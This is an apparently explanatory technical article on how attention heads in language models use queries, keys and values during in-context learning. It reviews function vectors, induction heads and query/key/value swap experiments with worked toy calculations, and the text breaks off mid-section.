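# Separating query, key and value contributions to in-context learning in attention heads

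## How attention heads use queries, keys and values to learn from a prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. The standard demonstration is a few-shot prompt, a short list of input-output pairs followed by an input on its own:

> hot → cold, early → late, full → empty, tall →

A model that continues with "short" has inferred from three pairs that the task is to give the opposite. Each pair is an *example*, and "tall" is the *test input*. Many papers call the test input the "query", but here "query" means a vector inside the model. A prompt with ten examples is a ten-shot prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the test input and no examples.

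The information that this prompt is about opposites is in its examples, not in the model's parameters. While the model runs, that information has to move from the examples to the last token (the arrow after "tall"), where the model predicts the next word. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, attention heads are the components that move information from one position in the text to another.

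### One attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. This vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one number, called a logit, for each item in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

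A head starts with three linear maps of the residual stream. For a token $i$ with residual vector $x_i$, it forms a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are parameters, the same for every token and every prompt. Now take the last token, $n$. The head compares the query at $n$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $n$, by a dot product:

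$$s_j = \frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original transformer). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, added the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot product of two long vectors tends to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the product has variance $d_k$, and they suspected that such large scores leave the next step with gradients too small for training. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

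$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i \le n} e^{s_i}}$$

Tokens after the reading token get no weight at all, so a model cannot look ahead. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $n$:

$$o_n = W_O \sum_{j \le n} a_j v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the part of the head's computation before $W_O$ as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all tokens.

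Suppose the head can read from only two tokens and their scores are 2 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the value of the higher-scoring token. Scores of 7 and 5 would give the same weights, since only differences between scores matter. A key's effect therefore depends on how its score compares with those of the other keys for the same query.

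### Routing and copying

The query and keys affect the output only through the weights $a_j$, which determine how the head distributes its attention over earlier tokens, called its *routing*. The values determine what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Elhage and colleagues made this separation explicit by multiplying out the matrices. Up to scaling, the score between two tokens is $x_n^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ act only as a product. Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit. A token that the head attends to contributes $W_O W_V x_j$, and they call this part the OV circuit.

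"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes an effect of separating where a head attends from what it copies. In a one-layer model, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and copies the same information from "keep" in both cases.

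"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also proposes a thought experiment that anticipates much of the later work. It involves running the model once, saving all the attention weights, and then running it again with those attention weights frozen at their saved values. In a model built only from attention heads, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because computing the attention weights was the only nonlinear step.

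Queries, keys and values can be separated within a head, but they all come from the same residual stream, so anything an earlier layer writes there can alter any of them. Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues identified in two-layer models, are the best-known case of an earlier layer acting through the keys. In a text that contains A B … A, a head in the first layer copies information about each token into the residual stream at the next token, so the stream at B also holds information about A. The induction head, in the second layer, builds its keys from that information. At the second A, its query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

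Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a behavioural definition. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output makes that token more likely. They tentatively suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was causal for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th. This measures how much a long context helps in general, which is not necessarily the same as learning a task from ten examples, as in a few-shot test.

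### Swapping an activation

To test whether an internal quantity matters, researchers run the model on one prompt and record an activation, which is any vector the model computes along the way. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the same activation with the recorded one, let the model finish, and measure how the answer changes. If only the first prompt had informative examples, and the model now favours the right answer on the second, the activation carried information about the task. Researchers call this method activation patching or an interchange intervention, and we call it a *swap* for short.

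### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to the outputs of whole heads, with an average over many prompts in place of a single recording. For each task they ran a model on 100 ten-shot prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then made prompts in which they had shuffled the example outputs, so that "hot" might go with "late" and the pairs no longer demonstrated anything. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over tasks and over 25 shuffled prompts per task, is the head's *average indirect effect*:

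$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \operatorname{mean}\big[\,P(\text{correct} \mid a := \bar a_t) - P(\text{correct})\,\big]$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$.

Few heads scored high. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the top ten. These heads attend mainly from the last token to the output words of the examples, where one would expect to find information about the task. The sum of their average outputs on a task is that task's *function vector*. Outputs from different layers can be added because all the heads write into the same residual stream.

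To test a function vector $v$, the experimenter injects it into a prompt that has no examples and checks whether the model's top prediction is correct. Injecting $v$ means adding it to the residual stream at the last token at some layer $\ell$, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor (1 in the original work). The *injection accuracy* is the share of correct predictions over a set of such prompts. Injecting $v$ about a third of the way up the layers raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

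Injection accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable. Todd and colleagues tested only inputs that the model already answers correctly with ten examples, so their percentages can be read as the portion of in-context performance that the vector carries. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extract a separate vector from each prompt, search over layers and scaling factors, and report the best accuracy they find, which is at least as high as the accuracy at any single setting in that search.

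The function vector appears to do more than push the model towards a set of likely answer words. Todd and colleagues argue against the simplest version of that account, in which the vector is a constant offset between word embeddings. An offset $v$ that took "big" to "small" and "small" to "big" would have to be zero, yet one antonym vector works in both directions. They also optimised a substitute vector to match the function vector's top 100 words almost exactly, and on antonyms it reached 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the real one. Adding the function vector in late layers has almost no effect, which suggests that later components have to process it to produce an answer.

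Work on newer models supports that reading. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Injecting the signal raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%, while injecting random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%. Silencing nine downstream heads that read out the signal reduced the 86% to 13%.

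In Qwen3 models, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found effective function vectors almost only at the separator tokens just before an answer is due. In Gemma 3 models, injecting function vectors did not get the models to perform the task on zero-shot prompts. Some heads that respond strongly to the examples also lower performance. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads into writers, which promote the right answer, and cancellers, which work against it. Setting the cancellers' output to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in each of six combinations of model and rule family.

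### Which heads few-shot performance depends on

By 2023 there were two candidate mechanisms for in-context learning, induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by an induction score, which is the attention it pays to the "right" earlier token in a repeated random sequence, and by a function-vector score, which is its indirect effect, computed much as Todd and colleagues had done. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score had no head in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical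 induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks, which removed any information specific to the prompt. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but this effect depended on heads that scored high as both types. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

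The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are ranked by their causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas induction heads are ranked by where they attend in random text. Function-vector heads would therefore be expected to do better on a few-shot test. Ranking heads on 26 tasks and testing on others guards against a fit to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this bias. The result is still more than an artefact of selection, because the gap is large and the remaining induction heads have almost no effect in larger models.

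The order reverses on the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads does more harm on this measure than removing function-vector heads. So the earlier claim about induction heads and the newer one about function-vector heads are partly about different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three further models: a baseline, one with added depth, and one that reuses its layers in a loop. The deeper and looped models rely more on induction heads than the baseline.

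In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change from a function-vector head into an induction head. They conjecture that induction is a simpler precursor of the function-vector mechanism, but acknowledge that this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

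All these interventions act on a head's whole output, which is a sum of values multiplied by attention weights. Suppose that overwriting a head's output in a shuffled prompt restores the right answer. The intact examples may have given the last token a better query, or given some example tokens keys that draw more attention. Or the weights may have been the same in both runs, and only the values carried the correct pairing of inputs and outputs. Any of these could produce the same average indirect effect, so measuring that effect can show that a head's output matters, but not whether the query, the keys or the values are responsible.

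## Swapping a query, a key or a value between two runs

Researchers can tell these cases apart by making the swap inside the head. They overwrite the head's query, some of its keys or some of its values with vectors recorded in another run, and the head computes its output from the mixture. The *source run* supplies the recorded vectors, and the *target run* receives them. Some papers use other names. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, call the target the "destination". Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, use "source" for the run they modify and "donor" for the run that supplies the vectors.

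### The procedure

1. Choose a source run and a target run that differ in one respect, such as the task that the examples demonstrate.
2. Align the tokens, so that every position that receives a vector in the target run has a counterpart in the source run.
3. Run the model on the source and record the queries, keys or values at the chosen heads and positions.
4. Run the model on the target and overwrite the same vectors with the recorded ones.
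5. Recompute each affected head's scores and softmax from the mixture, take the weighted sum of the values, and let the model finish.
6. Read the metric and compare it with the metric in an untouched target run.

The choice of source prompt determines what a swap can show. Darade and Thorat trained small transformers to extract a digit. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model outputs the digit at position D when N is written in base B. They swapped the keys and values that the output positions read from the token holding D. For each prompt they used three sources, which differed from it only in N, only in B or only in D. Swapping from the sources that differed in N or B left every answer unchanged, while swapping from the source that differed in D changed 99.84% of the answers to the source's answer. So the output positions take only D from that token, even though a linear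 readout fitted to the token's activations could recover N/B^D, which depends on all three inputs, almost perfectly. A source that differed in all three inputs would also have changed the answers, but without showing which input mattered. Because the keys and values were swapped together, the experiment does not separate their contributions.

The last token's query is easy to align because every prompt has a last token, but keys and values need more care. When Wang and colleagues swap keys between examples, they take the replacement from an example of the same task with the same number of tokens, which keeps the prompt length and every token's position unchanged.

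The metric can be a head's attention weights, the logit of a particular answer or the accuracy over many prompts. Sen Sharma and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities when they search for heads, because logits respond more linearly to an intervention. For their main comparison, Wang and colleagues use a less direct metric, the injection accuracy of a function vector extracted from the mixed computation.

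### A small head to work with

In a toy case, a head attends from the last token to two examples. Every vector has one entry, so queries, keys and values are numbers and $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 1. We also set $W_O$ to 1. The first example's value is always 0, so the output is the attention weight on the second example times that example's value. We use this output as the measure of performance.

The head runs twice. In the *baseline run* it performs poorly and in the *full run* it performs well, and the aim is to explain the difference. With two examples, the softmax depends only on the gap between their scores, which is the query times the difference between the keys:

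$$a_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q\,(k_2 - k_1)}}$$

In the baseline run the query is 0 and the keys are equal, so the gap is 0 × 0 = 0 and each example gets half the attention. In the full run the query is 1 and the keys differ by 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, so the second example gets four times the weight of the first. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

A *mixed run* takes some of its parts from the baseline run and the rest from the full run. Two mixed runs treat the query and keys as one part, the routing:

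| Run | Score gap | Weights | Second value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Full routing, baseline values | 1.386 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Baseline routing, full values | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Full | 1.386 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 10 | 8 |

### What each swap changes

A query swap gives every token a new score, $s_j = q^{\text{source}} \cdot k_j^{\text{target}} / \sqrt{d_k}$, but keeps the target run's keys and values. The effect of the new query therefore depends on the target run's keys. If the small head's baseline run receives only the query from the full run, the score gap is 1 × 0 = 0, so the weights remain at 0.5.

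Swapping the key at one token changes only that token's score, but it changes every token's attention weight because the weights have to sum to one. If the new key raises the score, the weights of all the other tokens shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same.

A value swap leaves the weights alone and changes the output by

$$\Delta o_n = W_O \sum_j a_j^{\text{target}} \left( v_j^{\text{source}} - v_j^{\text{target}} \right)$$

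The head weights each new value by the attention its token already receives in the target run. If the head gives a token no attention, replacing that token's value does nothing, even if the new value is informative. A value swap can therefore have no effect either because the values carry nothing relevant or because the head does not attend to their tokens in the target run.

Swapping queries and swapping keys changed a vision-language model's answers in different ways in an experiment by Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text, a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. Suppose the target asks for the star and the source asks for the heart, and the shapes are in different panels in the two images. Swapping the queries at the word that names the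 shape, in eight selected heads, made the model answer for the heart instead of the star, giving the letter inside the heart in the target image in 81.0% of cases. Swapping the keys of the image tokens, also in eight heads, made the model use the star's position in the source image, and it gave the letter in that panel of the target image in 83.1% of cases. With both swaps, the model went to the panel that held the heart in the source image in 95.0% of cases.

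In all of these runs, the letter still came from the target image, because later heads retrieve it. When 32 of those heads read the source's image values, the model chose the same panel as before but gave the letter from the source image in 93.7% of cases.

### Copying or freezing the attention pattern

Researchers can also copy a head's attention weights from one run to the other. For a single head, this has the same result as swapping the query and the keys of every token the head reads, because the same query and keys produce the same weights. This method measures the total effect of routing but cannot separate the query's contribution from that of the keys.

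Copied attention weights are also tied to positions. Sen Sharma and colleagues record a query from a prompt that asks, for example, for the fruit in one list, and write it into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in a different list. The head then attends to the fruit in the second list, wherever it appears. If they had copied the weights instead, the head would have attended to the position where the fruit was in the first list.

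Freezing the attention pattern is the older technique. Olsson and colleagues used it in their ablations, removing one head's output while holding the attention weights in the rest of the model at their recorded values. A model built only from attention heads is linear once its attention weights are frozen, apart from a rescaling by the normalisation layers, so ablating a head this way is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that contains that head. This no longer holds once the model has MLP layers, which most transformers place after attention, because these layers are nonlinear and the effects of separate changes to their input do not necessarily sum.

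Freezing attention patterns also hides some effects by design, because an ablation can then affect later heads only through the values they copy. The first-layer head in an induction circuit acts mainly through the induction head's keys. Ablating it with frozen patterns would leave the induction head attending to the right token, so the measurement would miss most of the first-layer head's effect.

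Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a third variant in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's researchers replaced a head's recorded attention pattern in two-layer models with an idealised one written by hand. This tests whether a description of the routing is complete, which a recorded pattern cannot do. The researchers compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the whole head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference for the first-layer head. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

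### Another prompt, or the same prompt under an ablation

The source run can use either a different prompt or the same prompt with part of the model's computation disabled. The swap shows which vectors carry the effect of the changed text or the disabled computation.

Wang and colleagues use both kinds. For the second, they compare a *contextualized run*, in which the model works normally, with an *uncontextualized run*, in which they set all attention to zero between tokens of different examples and between the examples and the test input. They keep the attention within each example and from the last token to everything before it. An example's keys and values then depend only on its own tokens and their positions. The tokens of the two runs already line up because both runs process the same prompt.

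The cut stops the examples from attending to each other, and it also stops the test input from attending to the examples. Because the last token attends to the test input, either change could cause a difference in the last token's query between the two runs.

Researchers can copy vectors from the full run into the baseline run or the other way around, and the two measurements may differ.

### How many heads, and for which readers

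Swapping one head at a time is the obvious way to find out which heads matter, but it can underestimate all of them. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that one new query was often too weak to change the answer of Llama-70B, because similar heads and backup mechanisms worked against it. They therefore learned a mask $m$ with one entry, 0 or 1, for every head in the model:

$$q \leftarrow m\, q^{\text{source}} + (1 - m)\, q^{\text{target}}$$

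They trained the mask on 1,024 examples to raise the logit of the item that fits the source's request and to suppress the other items, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected heads small. They then tested the selected heads together on 512 examples that the model answers correctly.

Gandikota and colleagues use a simpler search. They swap each of the model's 1,152 heads one at a time on 200 pairs of prompts, rank the heads by their effect, and use 100 further pairs to decide how many of the top heads to swap together. They then test the selected heads on 500 new pairs. Ranking heads individually can miss those that matter only in combination, which a jointly learned mask can find. Both methods select heads for having a large effect, so a fair estimate of that effect requires new prompts.

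Wang and colleagues compare queries, keys and values by swapping them at all heads, so they don't have to select heads. This measures the effect of each kind of vector across the whole model but shows little about where that effect arises. The number of layers swapped matters in the same way. Darade and Thorat got the 99.84% figure by swapping keys and values in every layer. When they swapped them only in the layer that had looked most important, 67.63% of the answers changed to the source's, with a range from 42.72% to 81.13% over three trained models.

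A query is used by only one token, but many later tokens read the same key or value. If a swap replaces an example's key for every reader, later examples attend differently. This changes their residual vectors and therefore their own keys and values in the next layers, so a key swap at one example also changes the values at several others. Wang and colleagues prevent this by replacing keys and values only where the last token reads them, while all other tokens still read the originals. Darade and Thorat restrict the replacement to the two output positions for the same reason. A swap confined to the last token cannot change the keys and values of any example, because no token in the prompt comes after it.

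Sen Sharma and colleagues select heads with a swap at the last token, a colon. When they test those heads, they swap at the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, so that less information leaks from the original request.

### Position encoding and shared keys

Many current models encode positions by rotating queries and keys before they compare them, a method known as rotary position encoding. A query at position $n$ becomes $R_n q$ and a key at position $j$ becomes $R_j k$, where the angle of the rotation grows with the position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

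$$(R_n q) \cdot (R_j k) = q \cdot R_{j-n}\, k$$

A researcher can record a query before or after this rotation. If it is recorded before, the target run rotates it for the position of the target's last token. If it is recorded after, it keeps the rotation for its old position, which causes errors when the prompts differ in length. For example, if the source prompt has 40 tokens and the target has 60, the head compares keys with a query rotated for position 40, so every distance is wrong by 20. The two methods give identical results when the prompts have the same length and the vector returns to the same position.

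Sen Sharma and colleagues record queries before the rotation. They also average the query over several versions of the source prompt, with the requested item at different places in the list. This removes information about the item's place and slightly improves the results. They take the success of these swaps as a sign that the heads respond to meaning and hardly to position. That is plausible, but the heads still receive position information during the test because the target run applies its own rotation.

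Shared keys cause a different problem, because overwriting a stored key changes the routing of every head that uses it. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Wang and colleagues study, has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values in each layer, so four heads share each set.

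To swap a key for one head alone, the experimenter has to compute that head separately. They make a private copy of the shared keys, replace the key in the copy, and use the head's query to recompute its scores, softmax and weighted sum. The other three heads keep their original results, and the layer then combines all the outputs as usual. The same procedure works for values, and for a key that should change only for the last token. Query swaps don't need it, and neither do swaps at all heads, because every head in a group should then receive the new key.

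### How a value in a low layer changes later queries

Within one head, a value swap holds the routing fixed. Across layers it does not, because the head's output enters the residual stream from which later heads form their queries. If a value swap changes the output by $\Delta o_n$, a later query at the same token becomes

$$q_n' = W_Q (x_n + \Delta o_n) = q_n + W_Q\, \Delta o_n$$

leaving aside normalisation and whatever the layers in between add.

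Suppose a later head's query is one tenth of the small head's output, and the later head's two keys differ by 2. In the baseline run the small head's output is 2, so the later query is 0.2, the score gap is 0.4 and the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. Swapping only the small head's values raises its output to 5. The later query becomes 0.5, the gap becomes 1.0, and the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The later head's routing has changed even though no query or key was swapped.

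Whether to let later queries change during a value swap depends on the question. If they can change, the swap measures all effects of the new value. To measure only the effect of content copied to the answer, the experimenter records the later queries in the untouched target run and reuses them during the swap.

Changing the outputs of earlier heads can affect the model's answer almost entirely through the queries of later heads. In the panel task, Gandikota and colleagues overwrote the outputs of 16 heads at the word that names the shape, which made the model choose the source's panel in 85.9% of cases. When they repeated this but kept the original queries in the 32 later heads that read the image, the model went back to its own answer in 98.4% of cases. When they instead kept the original queries in 32 random heads, the model still chose the source's panel in 86.5% of cases.

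Key swaps need the same precaution, because a new key in a low layer changes what its head attends to, which changes the last token's queries in later layers. Wang and colleagues record the last token's queries at the function-vector heads in one run, then hold them fixed in a second run while replacing the examples' keys. They say their value swaps also keep queries and keys fixed.

### Are mixed runs too unnatural to learn from?

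A mixed run combines vectors that the model did not compute together and might never compute together. Since a token's key and value come from the same residual vector, a change in the prompt that alters one will usually alter the other. In the small head, the output of 3.2 requires the second example's key from the full run and its value from the baseline run, and there may be no prompt that produces both.

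This matters because the layers above then receive an input unlike any they were trained on. They may fail for that reason alone, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the failure to the missing query or value. The unusual input may also activate a pathway that ordinary prompts do not. In that case the swap succeeds, but it reveals something the model does not normally do.

Darade and Thorat raise a related worry that ablations can put a model in an unnatural state by removing a route entirely. For this reason, they moved from blocking attention to swaps, which keep the route working but change the content it delivers. A swap is a milder intervention, but it still creates a mixture of two runs.

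Well-designed pairs help distinguish a transferred signal from damage to the model, because damage is less likely to produce one particular wrong answer. Gandikota and colleagues construct each pair so that five outcomes lead to five different letters: nothing moved, the finished answer moved, the choice of panel moved, the request moved, or the layout moved. In 81.0% of cases, the model gives the letter expected if the request moved. Damage alone gives no reason to expect that letter so often.

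Overwriting so many vectors might have the same effect in any heads, so Gandikota and colleagues repeated the swap with random heads from the same layers. Swapping the 16 selected heads moved the choice of panel in 85.9% of cases, while swapping random heads did so in at most 0.1%. This rules out general damage from the number of overwritten heads, but the effect could still be an artefact specific to the selected heads, which the search chose because swapping them has a large effect.

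Testing whether a swap disrupts the model merely because the new vector is foreign requires a second swap that is just as foreign but should change nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, ran such a control in vision transformers. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions. Some sinks have values close to zero, so a head can attend to them and add almost nothing. Replacing the value of such a sink with another sink's value hardly affected the final layer, while replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted it. Both replacements were foreign to the image, so foreignness alone cannot explain the disruption.

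Wang and colleagues could have used the same control for their key swaps, which compare two classes of example. In a past-tense task, "let → let" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "copy the word", while "make → made" is unambiguous. Their two swaps replace the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from unambiguous ones, and the reverse. A swap between two unambiguous examples would show how much attention is disturbed just because a key comes from another example.

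They swapped in both directions as a safeguard, and they argue that this rules out an accidental mismatch between the last token's query and the examples that kept their keys. The safeguard would be stronger if the two directions predicted opposite results. Here both should make the examples more alike and so remove the preference for unambiguous ones, but general damage might also remove it. However, attention returned to the usual pattern of favouring recent examples, and there is no obvious reason why damage would restore that pattern. Gandikota and colleagues report a case with opposite predictions, although it concerns the outputs of heads. When the model was listing several letters, a swap in one direction made it continue a finished list in 100.0% of cases, and a swap in the other made it stop an unfinished list in 96.8%. Swapping random heads had these effects in only 0.2% and 0.0%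 of cases.

The objection is stronger against results with only a single accuracy. If a mixed run yields a function vector with low injection accuracy, its routing may be poor, or the model may be unable to handle that combination of routing and values, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. The uncontextualized run makes the result even harder to interpret because that run is itself the product of an ablation.

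## What single swaps show about in-context learning

Studies that swap one kind of vector at a time reach different conclusions about where a model holds what it has learned from its prompt. Some point to queries and others to keys or values, and a small change to the prompts can move the result from values to keys. These findings conflict only if the same component of a head is responsible in every case. A swap measures how much each component contributes to the difference between two particular runs, so a component can contribute only if it differs between them.

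The small head from the previous section shows how far this goes. Its full run has a query of 1, keys that differ by 1.386 and a second value of 10, and its output is 8. Now compare the full run with three others, each of which changes one component:

| Change from the full run | Score gap | Weight on second example | Second value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.386 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Query is −1 instead of 1 | −1.386 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
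| The two keys trade places | −1.386 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Second value is 2.5 instead of 10 | 1.386 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 |

All three changed runs give an output of 2. If the query changed, copying the query from the full run restores the output to 8, and copying the keys or values has no effect. If the keys changed, only copying the keys restores it, and if the value changed, only copying the value does. The head's parameters are the same throughout. A researcher who had only one of these pairs of runs might conclude that the head works through its queries, keys or values, but the result depends on which of the three changed between the runs.

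Changing the text of a real prompt rarely isolates one component this cleanly, because the change alters the residual stream and therefore the query, key and value vectors in later layers. The three kinds of vector can still change by very different amounts.

### Changing the request

Sen Sharma and colleagues changed the request in the prompt. In their query swaps, the source prompt requests the fruit in one list, and the target prompt requests a different kind of item, such as the vehicle, from another list that also includes a fruit. If the last token's query carries the request, the swap should make the model name the fruit in the target's list. If the query carries only the source's finished answer, such as "peach", there is no particular reason to expect the model to name the fruit in the target's list.

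In Llama-70B, the learned mask described above selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total and mostly in the middle layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues call these *filter heads*. The heads' *causality score* is the share of test prompts on which swapping all their queries makes the item that fits the source's request the most probable item in the target's list.

The heads scored 0.863 for object categories, the kind of request the mask was trained on. They scored 0.836 when the request was for a person of a certain profession, 0.576 for a landmark in a certain country, 0.504 for a person of a certain nationality, and 0.041 for a word that rhymes with another. These heads' queries therefore do not carry a request for a rhyme. Other heads' queries might, since the search for heads used only object categories.

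Two controls make it hard to attribute the high scores to a transferred answer or to general damage. The score was still 0.80 when the source list contained no item of the requested kind, and so no answer to transfer. Swapping the queries of 79 random heads gave a score of 0.00. The selected heads still found the right item among seven wrong ones in the target's list, with a score close to 0.8. Adding the queries for two kinds of item produced a query that selects an item of either kind, with a score of 0.65.

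In a further experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the source's query, then swapped the keys of two items in the target run, the fruit and an item that fitted neither request, leaving the values in place. A head with a query for a fruit should then attend to the unrelated item's position, where the fruit's key now is, and copy the unrelated item's value. The model ranked the unrelated item highest in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). So the keys determined which position the heads attended to, and the model output the item whose value was there.

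The connection to in-context learning is indirect, because these prompts state the task in words and give no examples. The top 79 function-vector heads, which are very important for few-shot prompts, scored only 0.002 here. The filter-head results show that a query can carry a task from one prompt to another, but they don't show whether examples can put the task in the query. Wang and colleagues address that question by swapping queries and keys in function-vector heads.

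### The same request before the list

The query swap stops working when the question comes before the list. The causality score drops to near zero, although Llama-70B answers 99.32% of the prompts correctly whether the question comes before or after the list. With the question first, the last token's query no longer determines which item the model names.

Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute this to when the model can match items to the request. A token receives information only from earlier tokens. If the list comes first, the vectors at its items cannot depend on the request, so the matching has to wait until the end of the prompt. If the request comes first, the model can check each item as it processes it and store the result at that item. The last token then only has to find the item stored as a match, and giving it a query with a different request does not change the stored result.

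To test this, they erased the ticks by replacing each item's residual vectors with vectors recorded for the same word in a text without any request. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came first, but was 96.06% when it came last. To plant a tick on the wrong item, they replaced each item's residual vectors with vectors from a run with a different request, chosen so that exactly one item satisfied the request in the run its vectors came from. At the same time, they replaced the last two tokens' residual vectors at a single layer with those from a source run. When that layer was early or in the middle of the model, the model chose the item with the planted tick, even though that item satisfied neither the source's request nor the target's.

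An item's residual vector feeds both its key and its value, so these replacements do not show which one carries the tick. The filter heads are still active in question-first prompts, since queries recorded there had a causality score of 0.398 when written into question-last prompts.

A few-shot prompt resembles the question-last order because the test input comes after all the examples. No example's key or value can depend on the test input, so the model cannot mark the relevant examples before reading it.

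### Exchanging the labels and changing a sentence

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, ran separate key and value swaps on few-shot prompts. Each example is a sentence followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar". The labels stand for two classes, for example sentences about animals and sentences about food, and the model can learn which label goes with which class only from the prompt. Gao and Gao studied three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with up to twelve examples. They measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

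Gao and Gao use pairs of prompts that match token for token except in one respect. One kind of pair swaps the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout and leaves the sentences unchanged, which reverses the right answer. Copying the keys and values of all label tokens from one run to the other, at every layer, reproduced the whole change in margin, which was −7.18 nats in Qwen, −5.55 in SmolLM3 and −4.92 in Llama. They point out that this had to happen. The prompts differ only at the label tokens, and other tokens can read the label tokens only through their keys and values. The swap therefore makes every other position compute exactly what it computes in the source run, so the result is a check on the software.

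Swaps limited to some of the layers are more informative. In Qwen, copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect, on 72 prompts with twelve examples. Three of the 72 sets of shared keys and values in these layers accounted for about half the effect, while random groups of three sets moved the margin by at most 0.03 nats. In SmolLM3, swapping both keys and values in the same layers moved the margin by −2.94 of the −5.55 nats, but this does not separate their contributions.

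In another kind of pair, the labels stay the same and one example gets a new sentence from the other class, so its label no longer agrees with the remaining examples. With six examples, the swap lowered the margin by 2.87 nats. Copying only the keys of the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 lowered it by 2.35 nats, 82% as much.

The eight heads that attend most selectively to matching labels show the same reversal between values and keys:

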